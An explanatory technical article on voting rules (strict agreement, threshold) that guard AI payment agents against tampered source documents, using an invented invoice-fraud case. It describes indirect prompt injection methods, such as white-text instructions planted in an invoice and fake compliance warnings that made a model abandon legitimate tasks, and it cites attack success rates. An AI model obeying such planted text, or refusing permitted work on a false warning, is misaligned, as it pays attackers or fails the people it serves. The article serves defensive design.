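# Threshold and strict-agreement voting for AI agents that read corruptible sources

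## What is being voted on, and what counts as a failure?

Strict-agreement voting and threshold voting are two rules for deciding whether an AI agent may take an irreversible action. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads documents and operates software tools. Both rules apply where several sources state the same fact and an attacker may have tampered with some of them. The model reads each source separately, ordinary code compares the readings, and the agent acts only if enough of them match. The rules differ in how much disagreement they allow. The idea of outvoting faulty or hostile participants dates to work on distributed computing in the early 1980s. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents that make payments in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*.

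In this invented example, a manufacturer's agent has to pay a supplier, Norbury Castings, and must first settle three fields: the payee, the amount and the account. It has five documents: the manufacturer's purchase order, the supplier's invoice, the carrier's delivery receipt, a testing laboratory's inspection certificate and a customs broker's entry. All five name the payee. Only the order and the invoice give a price, and only the invoice gives a bank account. An attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and altered the invoice so the money will go to Norbury Holdings, a company the attacker owns.

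### How one document can mislead the model

The attacker could overwrite the supplier's name on the invoice or use indirect prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no direct access to an AI system plants text in material that the system will later process, and the model treats the text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides in a CV an order to approve the application. On the invoice, the attacker might write in white type that the supplier has changed its name and that the model should report the payee as Norbury Holdings. If the model complies, its answer is an ordinary company name that will pass a format check.

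A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from the data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the problem, and advises designers to use deterministic safeguards that contain no language model to limit what the system can do. A program that counts matching readings is such a safeguard, although a model still supplies the readings.

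How often injections succeed depends on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one external source, such as an email or a file, and had to hide the manipulation from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also see the preceding conversation, which a real fraudster usually could not.

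Some later results are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% success after 15 attempts on a more general test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. The tests differ too much for these numbers to rank the models, but a firm that pays thousands of invoices cannot treat them as zero. Criminals are already trying such attacks. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* describes a live campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered, in which a payment scam was hidden behind what looked like software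 documentation.

One family of defences labels each input by its origin and lets only trusted inputs decide an important action. Pandey and colleagues point out that these labels determine whether data may influence an action but don't show whether the data is correct. If the value an action depends on comes only from untrusted documents, the agent has to refuse, even when the documents are sound. Voting lets the agent use untrusted documents, on the assumption that the attacker has corrupted only a few of them.

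### From five documents to a tally

If the agent pasted all five documents into one prompt, the planted line in the invoice could change how the model read the other four. Isolated reading prevents this by giving the model each document in a separate call. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, used the same principle to defend systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. In their defence, a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group of passages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar design, in which one model call per file returns only a yes or no on whether the file contains an invoice. An attacker can't use that answer to pass on further instructions.

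In the payment example, each call returns a payee name, and that reading is the source's vote. Before counting, code converts the readings to a standard form, a step called canonicalization. Pandey and colleagues compare amounts by numeric value, accounts by their letters and digits alone, and payee names after normalizing the text, so that "NORBURY CASTINGS" and "Norbury Castings" count as one value. Free text is harder to compare because, as Xiang and colleagues note, a program cannot easily recognise "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. A value's support is the number of sources whose reading matches it, and its dissent is the number whose reading does not.

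The designer also has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for. The corruption budget, k, is the largest number of the fact's N sources that the attacker is assumed to control. The designer cannot check this assumption from the documents. In Pandey and colleagues' model, the attacker can, within this budget, set any value, issue any number of records and study the voting rule beforehand. A source here means an origin of evidence that the attacker must corrupt separately, so ten copies of the altered invoice still count as one vote. In the example, N = 5 and k = 1, assuming that the five organisations' systems are separate.

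The two rules are then short:

- Strict agreement executes a value only if all N sources give it, and otherwise abstains.
- The unique-threshold rule executes a value if its support is at least N − k and no other value reaches that support, and otherwise abstains.

Abstaining means refusing to act and passing the case to a human. With five sources and a budget of one, the threshold is four.

| Tally for the payee | Strict agreement | Unique-threshold rule, k = 1 |
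|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | executes | executes |
| 4–1 | abstains | executes the value with four votes |
| 3–2 | abstains | abstains |

The altered invoice produces the 4–1 tally. Strict agreement holds the payment, while the threshold rule lets it go to Norbury Castings, as it would have without the attack.

At 3–2, a simple majority vote would pay, but the threshold rule does not. At least two sources disagree with the true name, whichever it is, and one corrupted source can account for only one of them. An assumption in the attack model must therefore have failed. Either the attacker controls more than one source or the language model has misread an honest document, and the money should not be sent in either case.

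After an abstention, security also depends on exactly what the human approves. In the formal analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injected call can use up a one-time permission for a tool before the intended call arrives, whereas permission for one exact call withstands the attack under the analysis's stated conditions. A clerk who clears the 3–2 case should therefore approve the specific payee, amount and account, not just "one payment".

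### False abstention and unsafe execution

A voting rule can fail in two ways. An unsafe execution is an executed action that differs from the correct one, such as a payment to Norbury Holdings. A false abstention is an abstention in an honest world, where no source is corrupted. In the attacked world, the attacker has corrupted up to k sources.

The same refusal can fall on either side of that line. Suppose strict agreement abstains on a 4–1 tally. If someone altered the invoice, the abstention belongs to the attacked world and has stopped a questionable payment, but the real supplier still hasn't been paid. If the invoice was sound and the model misread it, the abstention is false. The agent sees the same tally in both cases, and experimenters can tell them apart only because they know which documents they tampered with.

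Neither failure rate means much without the other. Always abstaining gives an unsafe-execution rate of zero, but nobody gets paid. A rule that always pays whoever the invoice names has a false-abstention rate of zero, but it pays any attacker who tampers with the invoice. Pandey and colleagues raise this problem with defences like their own, noting that one that "abstains freely is safe for a trivial reason". The later comparison of the two rules therefore needs both rates, measured on the same models and similar documents.

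Even the pair is incomplete, because an attacker may want the system to refuse. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) planted fabricated warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, in low-trust text that agents would read while doing legitimate work. Across 51 pairs of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed the clean version but failed the one with the false warning in 9.8% of pairs. When the prompt also told the model to put caution first, the figure rose to 86.3%, though the model still completed 96% of the clean tasks. In those tests the model decided whether to stop, whereas under a vote the code decides. But strict agreement allows a simpler version of the same attack, since altering one document is enough to block the payment. A false-abstention rate does not count payments blocked this way, because it covers only honest worlds.

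Computer scientists have long divided the requirements on a program into safety, that nothing bad happens, and liveness, that something good eventually does. For a voting rule, safety means never executing a wrong action, and liveness means executing the correct one when it should be executed. Pandey and colleagues turn this into two definitions. Let f(x) be the field's true value, let C be the set of sources the attacker controls, let M_C(x) be the rule's output under that corruption, and let ⊥ stand for abstention. Then for every C containing at most k sources:

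- safety with abstention requires M_C(x) to be either f(x) or ⊥;
- exact-value tolerance requires M_C(x) = f(x).

A rule that always abstains satisfies safety with abstention but not exact-value tolerance. Strict agreement cannot achieve exact-value tolerance against an attacker who can corrupt one or more sources, because a single corrupted source can always break unanimity. The unique-threshold rule can achieve it provided that N > 2k, as the next section derives.

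### What the vote takes for granted

A rule meets these definitions only under certain conditions, one of which is that the attacker cannot impersonate a source. If the code accepts any file labeled as a laboratory certificate, the attacker can forge four more documents and win the vote without corrupting any source. Each reading therefore needs an origin that the attacker cannot fake, and each origin gets one vote however many records it issues.

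The agent must also identify the transaction from the user's request before it reads any untrusted document. Otherwise a planted instruction could steer it to a different order. Five authentic documents might agree about that order, and the vote would then confirm the details of a payment that nobody asked for. Pandey and colleagues use the trusted request to set the operation, the transaction's identifier, the eligible sources, the permitted destinations and a cap on the amount, and they let the documents fill in only what remains open. This resembles the plan-then-execute pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, and like that pattern, it does not help if the injection is in the user's own prompt.

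Finally, the model must read honest sources correctly. This is the assumption that fails in ordinary use, without an attacker. A designer can enforce the other two with signatures and fixed code, but a language model does the reading, and its output can vary between documents that state the same fact. Pandey and colleagues encountered a vendor name that contained Cyrillic characters. Some models sometimes returned it in Latin letters, and the canonicalization step did not map one script to the other, so a reading that identified the right company counted as dissent.

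The honest world, where no source is corrupted, shows how much depends on this assumption. If all five sources state the same payee and the model reads them all correctly, the tally is always 5–0, so both rules execute and neither can produce a false abstention. The false abstentions recorded in experiments must therefore come from readings that differ when the underlying facts do not, and a single such reading is enough to make strict agreement abstain.

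Isolated reading does not solve this problem. It prevents the text of one document from affecting how another is read, but the same model, prompt and canonicalization code usually handle all five documents. A fault in any of these can affect several votes at once, so Pandey and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the sources that the attacker has not touched are read correctly.

### Fields with only one source

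The supplier's account number appears only on the invoice, so N = 1. With k = 1, the threshold N − k is zero. Every possible account number meets that threshold, even with no votes, so there is no unique winner and the rule abstains. Strict agreement does worse because a lone source is always unanimous. The agent would pay the attacker's account unless the designer also required a minimum number of sources, as Pandey and colleagues do.

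A better way of counting votes would not help. Suppose the invoice gives account B. The supplier may really use B, or it may use A and the attacker replaced it with B. The agent sees the same page in both cases, so any rule that pays B on this evidence will be wrong in one of them.

The agent needs a trusted anchor, a record assumed to be beyond the attacker's reach. Pandey and colleagues require the account to pass two checks: it must match the payee's name at the bank, and it must appear on a list of accounts that the buyer approved when it took the supplier on. The amount is checked differently, because an order and an invoice play different roles and are not two reports of the same figure. The code checks that the invoiced sum does not exceed the authorized order plus a tolerance. This caps the loss, but a modest overcharge can still get through.

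The payment goes out only when all three fields pass. If the account is missing from the approved list, the payment is blocked, even if the vote on the payee is unanimous and the supplier really has changed banks. Somebody then has to update the list, and the safety of the account field depends on how carefully they check the request.

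## What does each voting rule guarantee, and why does N have to exceed 2k?

Five separate organisations name the payee, so a vote can settle that field, and counting sources shows how much the vote can guarantee. Suppose the model reads every document perfectly. Each source outside the attacker's control then yields the true value f(x), and the rest yield whatever the attacker chooses. The budget k, which the designer writes into the rule, can differ from c, the number of sources the attacker actually controls in a given case.

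### Strict agreement needs one honest source

Strict agreement executes a value v only if all N sources give v. If even one of them is honest, it gave f(x), so v is f(x). A wrong value can be executed only when the attacker controls all N sources, so Pandey and colleagues class the rule as safe, with abstention, against N − 1 corruptions.

This proof does not use the budget k, so a designer who uses strict agreement does not have to estimate the attacker's strength. The designer only has to believe that at least one source is out of the attacker's reach. An attacker who alters four of the five Norbury documents still cannot send the money to Norbury Holdings.

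An attacker can still block the payment by altering one document, and every source the designer adds gives the attacker another way to do so. With twenty sources, the attacker would have to corrupt all twenty to steal the payment but could block it by corrupting any one.

### The unique-threshold rule is safe even when N is at most 2k

If the attacker stays within the budget, at least N − k sources are honest and give f(x), so f(x) always reaches the threshold of N − k. The rule is safe because it executes a value only if no other value reaches the threshold, so it can execute only f(x).

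The rule executes the true value, f(x), only if no wrong value also reaches the threshold of N − k votes. Only the attacker's sources vote for a wrong value, so it gets at most k votes and can reach the threshold only if k ≥ N − k, or equivalently N ≤ 2k. In that case, the attacker can put all k votes on one wrong value, so that two values reach the threshold and the rule abstains. When N > 2k, no wrong value can reach the threshold, and the rule executes f(x) under every attack within budget. N sources can therefore support a budget of at most ⌊(N − 1)/2⌋, which is one for three or four sources and two for five or six.

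The condition N > 2k guarantees that the rule executes, but the rule is safe without it. With three sources and a budget of k = 2, an attacker who alters two documents produces a 2–1 tally in favour of Norbury Holdings. A majority vote would pay Norbury. This rule abstains because both names reach its threshold of one and its uniqueness clause allows only one name to do so. If the designer dropped that clause and let the larger count win, the attacker would get the money. Pandey and colleagues make the same point about the clause, although their main text gives the condition for this danger as N < 2k and their appendix gives it as N ≤ 2k. The appendix is right, because a tie is already possible when N equals 2k.

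That tie can occur with four sources and an attack budget of two. If the attacker makes both altered documents name the same false payee, the tally is 2–2, both names reach the threshold of two, and the rule abstains. If the altered documents name different false payees, the tally is 2–1–1 and only the true name reaches the threshold. The rule then pays on two votes out of four, which is sound under these assumptions because three documents disagree with each false name and the attacker can have altered only two.

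With two sources and a budget of one, the threshold is one. A 2–0 tally executes, and at 1–1 both values reach the threshold and the rule abstains, which is exactly how strict agreement behaves. The two rules coincide whenever N = k + 1, because every value that appears at all then has enough votes and only unanimity leaves a single one. They also coincide at k = 0, where the threshold is N. For five sources, the unique-threshold rule treats two-way splits as follows:

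| Budget k | Threshold N − k | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | executes | abstains | abstains |
| 1 | 4 | executes | executes | abstains |
| 2 | 3 | executes | executes | executes |
| 3 | 2 | executes | executes | abstains |
| 4 | 1 | executes | abstains | abstains |

Planning for a stronger attacker makes the rule more permissive up to k = 2 and stricter after that. The rows for k = 1 and k = 3 are identical, as are those for k = 0 and k = 4. A simpler family of rules explains why.

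### Wrong votes against missing votes

A threshold rule executes a value when at least q of the N sources give it, with q above N/2 so that two values can never both qualify. If the attacker controls c sources, a wrong value has at most c votes, so the rule makes no wrong payment as long as c ≤ q − 1. The true value has at least N − c votes, so the rule makes the right payment as long as c ≤ N − q. The first limit applies to wrong votes and the second to missing votes, where a source stays silent or gives some other value. A corrupted source can therefore count toward both limits.

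The two tolerances add up to N − 1 whatever q is:

(q − 1) + (N − q) = N − 1

Raising q by one means the system tolerates one more corrupted source before safety fails, but one fewer before execution fails. Only adding sources increases the sum of these two tolerances. With five sources, a three-vote requirement stays safe with up to two wrong votes and can still execute with up to two missing. The limits are three wrong and one missing if four votes are required, and four wrong and none missing if all five are.

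Strict agreement is the extreme case, q = N. The unique-threshold rule with N > 2k uses q = N − k. A designer who sets k = 1 with five sources therefore gets more safety than k = 1 requires, since even three altered documents cannot produce a wrong payment, although two can block the right one. This is why the row for k = 1 matches the row for k = 3. To withstand k corrupted sources, a rule needs k ≤ q − 1 to prevent a wrong payment and k ≤ N − q to ensure the right one can still go through. Adding these inequalities gives 2k ≤ N − 1, so a rule can provide both guarantees only if N > 2k, whatever the value of q.

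The same arithmetic applies to repetition codes, which send each bit N times over a noisy line. With five copies, a receiver that only checks for errors can detect up to four flipped copies, because only flipping all five produces another valid message. A receiver that takes the majority can correct up to two flips. A receiver can also correct one flip and detect two or three. In general, it can correct up to t flips and detect up to s, where s ≥ t, if s + t ≤ N − 1.

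Strict agreement works like a code used only to detect errors, except that disagreements go to a human instead of triggering a retransmission. At N = 2k + 1, the unique-threshold rule works like a code used only to correct errors, so it can return a wrong answer without warning when there are more than k errors. For example, if three of five documents were altered to name Norbury Holdings, a rule requiring three votes would pay Norbury, while strict agreement would abstain.

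Pandey and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that the leading value beat the runner-up by more than 2k votes. One changed vote can shrink a lead by two, so a lead that large would survive k further changes after the count. But if an attacker has already corrupted k sources, the true value leads by only N − 2k, which exceeds 2k only when N > 4k. Protecting against one corrupted source therefore takes five sources, compared with three under the threshold rule.

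### Could a cleverer rule abstain less often?

Theorem 1 in Pandey and colleagues covers when a safe rule may execute a whole action, meaning the payee, amount and account together. They call an action feasible if it satisfies the trusted request and some set of at most k corrupted sources would explain every reading that disagrees with it. Let F_k be the set of feasible actions. The theorem states that a rule that is safe against k corruptions may execute an action a if and only if F_k = {a}. If more than one action is feasible, every safe rule must abstain.

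The proof extends the argument about the account number that only the invoice states. Suppose there are four sources, a budget of two and a 2–2 split between Norbury Castings and Norbury Holdings. In one possible world, Castings is the true payee and the attacker altered the two documents that name Holdings. In another, Holdings is the true payee and the attacker altered the two that name Castings. Both worlds stay within the budget and produce the same four readings, so a rule that pays either company is wrong in one of them. The same argument applies to any two feasible actions. Conversely, if only one action is feasible, it is the true action in every world that fits the evidence and the budget, so executing it cannot be a mistake.

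The rule that executes an action when it is the only feasible one, and otherwise abstains, therefore acts at least as often as any other safe rule. Pandey and colleagues call it maximally live. For a single field, a value is feasible when at most k sources dissent from it, meaning it has at least N − k votes, so the unique-threshold rule is this optimal rule applied to one field. Strict agreement is not maximally live, because it abstains on a 4–1 vote with k = 1 even though only one value is feasible.

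The proof leaves one case open, a 3–2 tally with a budget of one, where no value is feasible. The theorem has the rule abstain here too. But with perfect reading, no attack within the budget can produce this tally, and the definition of safety covers only evidence that can arise. Abstaining is a sensible precaution, but the two-worlds argument does not show that it is necessary.

Raising k ends some abstentions but not others. Pandey and colleagues argue that nobody can object to the number of abstentions "without enlarging k". That is correct for a 3–2 split, where setting k = 2 lowers the threshold to three and the rule no longer abstains. It is not correct for a 2–2 split among four sources, where the rule abstains at every k from zero to three and only another source can break the tie.

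### Deciding field by field costs some payments

The system that Pandey and colleagues built decides each field separately instead of searching for feasible whole actions. This is still safe where fields go to a vote. If k corrupted sources can explain every disagreement with a whole action, the same sources can explain the disagreements within each field, so a whole action is feasible only if each of its values is feasible in its own field. The true action is always feasible, so when every field has exactly one feasible value, the true action is the only feasible one.

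It abstains more. In a variant of the Norbury case with a budget of one, suppose the purchase order, the invoice and the customs entry all state the currency, but only the purchase order and the invoice name the payee.

| Field | Purchase order | Invoice | Customs entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Norbury Castings | Norbury Holdings | not stated |
| Currency | euros | dollars | euros |

If the agent votes on each field separately, the currency passes 2–1 but the payee ties 1–1, so the agent abstains. If it decides both fields together, it can pay. Dollars could be right only if the attacker had corrupted two sources, and the limit is one, so the currency is euros and the invoice is the corrupted source. The purchase order must then be honest, so the payee is Norbury Castings. The joint rule resolves the payee because it allows only one corrupted source across both fields, whereas separate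 votes in effect allow a different one in each.

This gain depends heavily on the model reading every document correctly. Suppose instead that the invoice was honest, the model misread its currency, and the attacker had altered the payee on the purchase order. The joint rule would discard the honest invoice and pay the attacker, while the field-by-field rule would abstain on the payee. The more cautious field-by-field rule may well be better when a language model does the reading.

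### The simulation over N and k

Pandey and colleagues ran the threshold rule against a simulated attacker, without a language model, for N from 2 to 8 and k from 1 to 3. For each combination where N exceeded k, they drew 4,000 attack configurations, including the one in which all k corrupted sources vote for the same rival, and recorded the worst outcome for the defender.

In the simulation, the rule executed the true value in every configuration once N reached 3 for k = 1, 5 for k = 2 and 7 for k = 3. With fewer sources, but still more than k, the attacker could force an abstention but never a wrong execution. Both boundaries match the proof. The simulation applied the same counting rule under the same assumptions as the proof, so it can check the code but can't show how well a model reads. The number of configurations matters little, because the proof already identifies the coordinated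 vote as the strongest attack.

### Why networks of distrustful machines need 3k + 1

Pandey and colleagues call N > 2k "the standard Byzantine bound", which may puzzle readers who know the term from distributed computing, where the usual requirement is N > 3k. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

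The two-worlds argument also shows that one traitor among three generals makes this impossible. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack because the loyal commander ordered it. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat will retreat, so when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

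Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, then takes the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each hold two true copies and one false one. Lamport and colleagues extend this to m traitors and prove that 3m + 1 generals are necessary and sufficient when no general can prove what another told him.

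The traitorous commander succeeds by telling different people different things. An attacker who alters an invoice gains nothing from that, because one program receives all the readings and makes the only decision. The conditions that He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, derive for groups of validating agents show where the extra k participants come from. Suppose a decision needs q votes out of N, k participants are malicious, and the others make no mistakes. Then:

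- q > k, or the malicious participants could approve a bad action by themselves;
- q ≤ N − k, or they could block a good action by staying silent;
- 2q − N > k, or two conflicting decisions could each collect q votes.

The last condition prevents conflicting decisions because any two groups of q voters share at least 2q − N members. If that is more than k, at least one shared member is honest, and an honest member does not vote for both decisions. Combining the requirements for preventing bad actions and allowing good ones gives N > 2k. Combining the requirements on silence and conflicting decisions gives N > 3k. A single trusted counter makes only one tally, so decisions cannot conflict and 2k + 1 sources are enough.

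The q-of-N trade-off also changes when no trusted party counts the votes. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) shows that when n machines must reach consensus over a network with unpredictable delays, a voting threshold h preserves agreement only if fewer than 2h − n of them send conflicting messages. It guarantees a decision with up to n − h silent machines. Seven machines with a threshold of five can therefore tolerate two of either kind. A trusted counter that requires five of seven votes also tolerates two missing votes, but it tolerates four wrong ones. If the threshold is unanimity, both arrangements tolerate six machines that send wrong or conflicting votes.

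Signatures do not always remove the need for the larger number. Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable signed messages let loyal generals agree despite any number of traitors, but their solution assumes that a general can tell when a message has failed to arrive. In the setting that Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli study, a machine cannot tell whether another machine is silent or slow, and consensus is impossible once a third of the machines are malicious, even with signatures.

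A firm might still want several counters so that one hacked server cannot release payments by itself. Those counters would have to agree with each other, so the larger number would apply to them but not to the documents. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, by Yin, Martin and colleagues, similarly divides replicated computer services into machines that agree on the order of requests and machines that carry them out. The machines that carry out requests can then tolerate faults in up to half their number, compared with a third in earlier designs. In their slides, Yin and colleagues give the saving as 2f + 1 copies of the service instead of 3f + 1, where f is the number of faulty copies.

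An agent can also save work by reading the last k of its 2k + 1 sources only when it needs them. *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar approach for services, which runs only f + 1 copies in normal operation and starts more when something fails. An agent voting on documents could read k + 1 sources first. If they all match, the value is correct, because at least one of the sources is honest. If they differ, the agent reads k more and applies the threshold rule to all 2k + 1. With k = 1, most invoices would need two readings, and only a disagreement would require a third.

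### No way of counting answers beats a corrupted majority

The sum of N − 1 applies to rules that require a fixed number of votes. A designer might hope to do better with something more elaborate, such as a lottery weighted by the tally. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) rules this out for any method that looks only at the final answers, treats all voters alike and treats all possible answers alike. No such method can do both of the following:

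- choose the correct answer with probability above one half whenever fewer than half the voters are corrupted;
- choose it with probability at least one half when ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 voters are corrupted.

The proof swaps which voters are honest and which are corrupted. With five voters, suppose three honest ones answer Castings and two corrupted ones answer Holdings. The method must choose Castings more than half the time. Now suppose Holdings is the true payee, and the three voters who answer Castings are corrupted while the two who answer Holdings are honest. The tally is the same, so the method still chooses Castings more than half the time. It therefore chooses the correct answer less than half the time, which violates the second requirement.

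The result concerns choosing the right answer, so strict agreement is still safe against N − 1 corrupted sources. Strict agreement gives up the first requirement, because it abstains as soon as one voter dissents. A designer can also stop treating voters equally, as when the list of approved accounts holds a veto.

*The Consensus Trap* proposes a different approach, in which several language models take turns extending one shared piece of reasoning, so that a minority can correct a mistake before the group answers. Its experiments used mathematics and logic problems, where a correction can be checked. A payee's name comes with no such reasoning to check, and if the readers could see each other's text, they would no longer be reading in isolation.

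Counting votes also cannot replace the assumption that honest voters read perfectly. He and Yu prove that if honest voters' errors are unlimited, every rule based only on who voted and how they voted will, under some pattern of errors, accept an invalid action with certainty.

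## Why do misreadings cost the strict rule more, and which threshold absorbs them?

Both rules' guarantees assume that the model reads every honest document correctly. Suppose instead that it misreads each honest source with probability p, independently of the others. A misreading is any reading that does not match the true value after canonicalization, so both the wrong company and the right company in a spelling the code does not recognise count. Pandey and colleagues counted abstentions but did not model misreadings this way. The percentages below are calculated from this assumption using binomial probability, not observed in experiments. Most use p = 4%, because strict agreement over three sources would then refuse roughly 12% of honest cases, the highest refusal rate that Pandey and colleagues recorded for that rule.

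### When nobody has tampered with the documents

Strict agreement needs N correct readings, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. Its false-abstention rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

or 11.5% with three sources and 18.5% with five. (Strictly, this includes the remote chance that all N readings give the same wrong value, in which case the rule would pay the wrong company instead of abstaining.)

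The unique-threshold rule allows k sources to dissent, so it fails only when the model misreads more than k of them. For k = 1 the probability is

1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

which comes to 0.5% with three sources and 1.5% with five.

Strict agreement refuses much more often because a single misreading is enough to cause a refusal, while the threshold rule refuses only after two misreadings in the same case. If each of N sources is misread with a small probability p, the refusal rate is about Np under strict agreement and about p² times the number of pairs of sources under the threshold rule. Halving p therefore roughly halves refusals under strict agreement and cuts them to about a quarter under the threshold rule. When p is 4%, strict agreement refuses about 25 times as often as the threshold rule with three sources and about 12 times as often with five.

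Adding documents without changing the budget makes both rates worse. The threshold rule's rate triples because three sources contain three pairs in which both readings could be wrong, while five contain ten. If a designer adds two documents and also raises the budget to k = 2, the rate falls to 0.06%, because three misreadings must then occur together.

An action with several voted fields fails if any one of them fails. If there are three such fields and errors are independent, strict agreement refuses 30.7% of honest cases with three sources and 45.8% with five. The threshold rule, still with k = 1, refuses 1.4% and 4.4%. Errors in real documents probably cluster more than this, and a smudged scan that spoils all three fields causes only one refusal.

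In the Norbury payment, only the payee goes to a vote. If the model misreads the account number, the result will almost certainly be missing from the approved list and the payment will stop. Across the five-source payee vote and the account check combined, strict agreement refuses 21.7% of honest payments and the threshold rule refuses 5.4%. Most of that 5.4% comes from the account number, which isn't voted on, so no voting rule can reduce it. If the model misreads the amount as €1,840 instead of €18,400, the figure still passes the check against the purchase order, and Norbury Castings receives a tenth of what it is owed.

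### When the attacker has already used the allowance

Now suppose that the attacker has altered the invoice. The invoice dissents from the true payee, and with k = 1 the threshold rule has no dissent left to allow. It needs N − k votes for Norbury Castings and has exactly N − k honest sources, so the model must read every one of them correctly. The rule fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(N − k)

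which is 7.8% with three sources and 15.1% with five. Pandey and colleagues describe the same mechanism: one misread honest source forces an abstention in an attacked case, whereas in a clean case the rule tolerates it.

The threshold rule still does much better than strict agreement, which abstains every time the corrupted source dissents. But against an attacker who uses the full budget, the threshold rule requires every honest source to agree, so it also abstains more often as sources are added. With seven sources and k = 1, its failure rate under attack reaches 21.7%.

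Attacked invoices are presumably a small share of the total, so they add little to the overall number of refusals. The 15.1% matters more to someone who wants to block a payment. Altering one document always blocks the payment under strict agreement, but under the threshold rule it works only about one time in seven, when the model also makes a mistake.

### What the leniency costs in safety

Some misreadings add a vote for the attacker's candidate as well as removing one from the true value, as when the model reads an honest delivery receipt as naming Norbury Holdings. The unique-threshold rule executes a wrong value only if N − k sources appear to give it. The attacker supplies k of those votes, so the model must also misread N − 2k honest sources as giving that same value. Strict agreement requires all N votes, so the model must misread all N − k honest sources that way.

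With three sources and k = 1, one such misreading defeats the threshold rule and two defeat strict agreement. With five sources, the numbers are three and four for k = 1, and one and three for k = 2. Whenever a designer uses the minimum number of sources for a budget, N = 2k + 1, and the attacker corrupts all k sources the budget allows, one coinciding misreading is enough to defeat the threshold rule.

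Let r be the chance that the model misreads an honest source as the exact value the attacker chose. Suppose one misreading in ten produces that value, so r = 0.4%. With three sources, one of them corrupted, the agent pays the attacker in about 0.8% of attacked cases under the threshold rule and about one in 60,000 under strict agreement. With five sources and k = 1, the threshold rule's rate is about one in four million, because three separate misreadings have to agree. Under the threshold rule, going from three sources to five roughly doubles the refusals under attack and makes wrong payments about 30,000 times rarer.

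There are two reasons to doubt that last figure. One is that the attacker has some influence over r. They can register a company whose name the model is likely to produce by mistake, such as Norbury Casting, without the final "s". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested models on images of bank cheques and found that mid-sized open models misspelled payees where letters looked alike, confusing g with y, s with z and e with i. An attacker who knew which letters a model confuses could choose the rival name accordingly.

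The other reason is that the calculation multiplies probabilities as if misreadings were independent. If one fault makes the model misread several documents in the same way, the chance of a wrong payment is at least the chance of that fault. He and Yu prove a general version for groups of validating agents, in which adding copies of the same validator does not lower this minimum.

### Separate budgets for two kinds of error

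He and Yu give the two kinds of error separate budgets. In their setting, agents vote on whether to approve a proposed action. The budget e is the largest number of non-malicious voters who would endorse the same invalid action. The budget u is the largest number whose support a valid action cannot use, because they reject it, time out or return an answer that the code cannot match. For documents, e becomes the number of honest sources that the model misreads as the attacker's value, and u the number of honest readings that fail to support the true one. If a decision takes q votes, then:

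- k + e must be below q, or corrupted sources and coinciding misreadings could together approve a wrong value;
- q must be at most N − k − u, or the true value could fall short.

Both can hold only if N > 2k + e + u. With perfect reading, e and u are zero, so this reduces to the familiar N > 2k. Their other condition, N > 3k + 2u, does not apply to a single trusted counter.

For five sources and one attacker, at p = 4%, the choices are as follows.

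| Votes required (q) | Coinciding misreadings withstood (e) | Unusable readings withstood (u) | False abstention | Abstention under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | none, since the attacker alone can block | 18.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.5% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.9% |

The row for four votes is the unique-threshold rule with k = 1. Its zero would appear with any number of sources, because the rule sets q at N − k, which leaves u = 0. Every spare source is used to protect against coinciding misreadings, so none is left to absorb an ordinary mistake during an attack. To absorb one, q has to be below N − k. In practice, the designer writes a larger budget into the rule than the number of sources the attacker is expected to control. With five documents and a written budget of two, q is 3, and abstention under attack falls from 15.1% to 0.9%.

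The safety margin shrinks at the same time. At q = 3, two coinciding misreadings are enough for the attacker to be paid. With r = 0.4%, the attacker is paid in about one attacked case in 10,000, compared with one in four million at q = 4.

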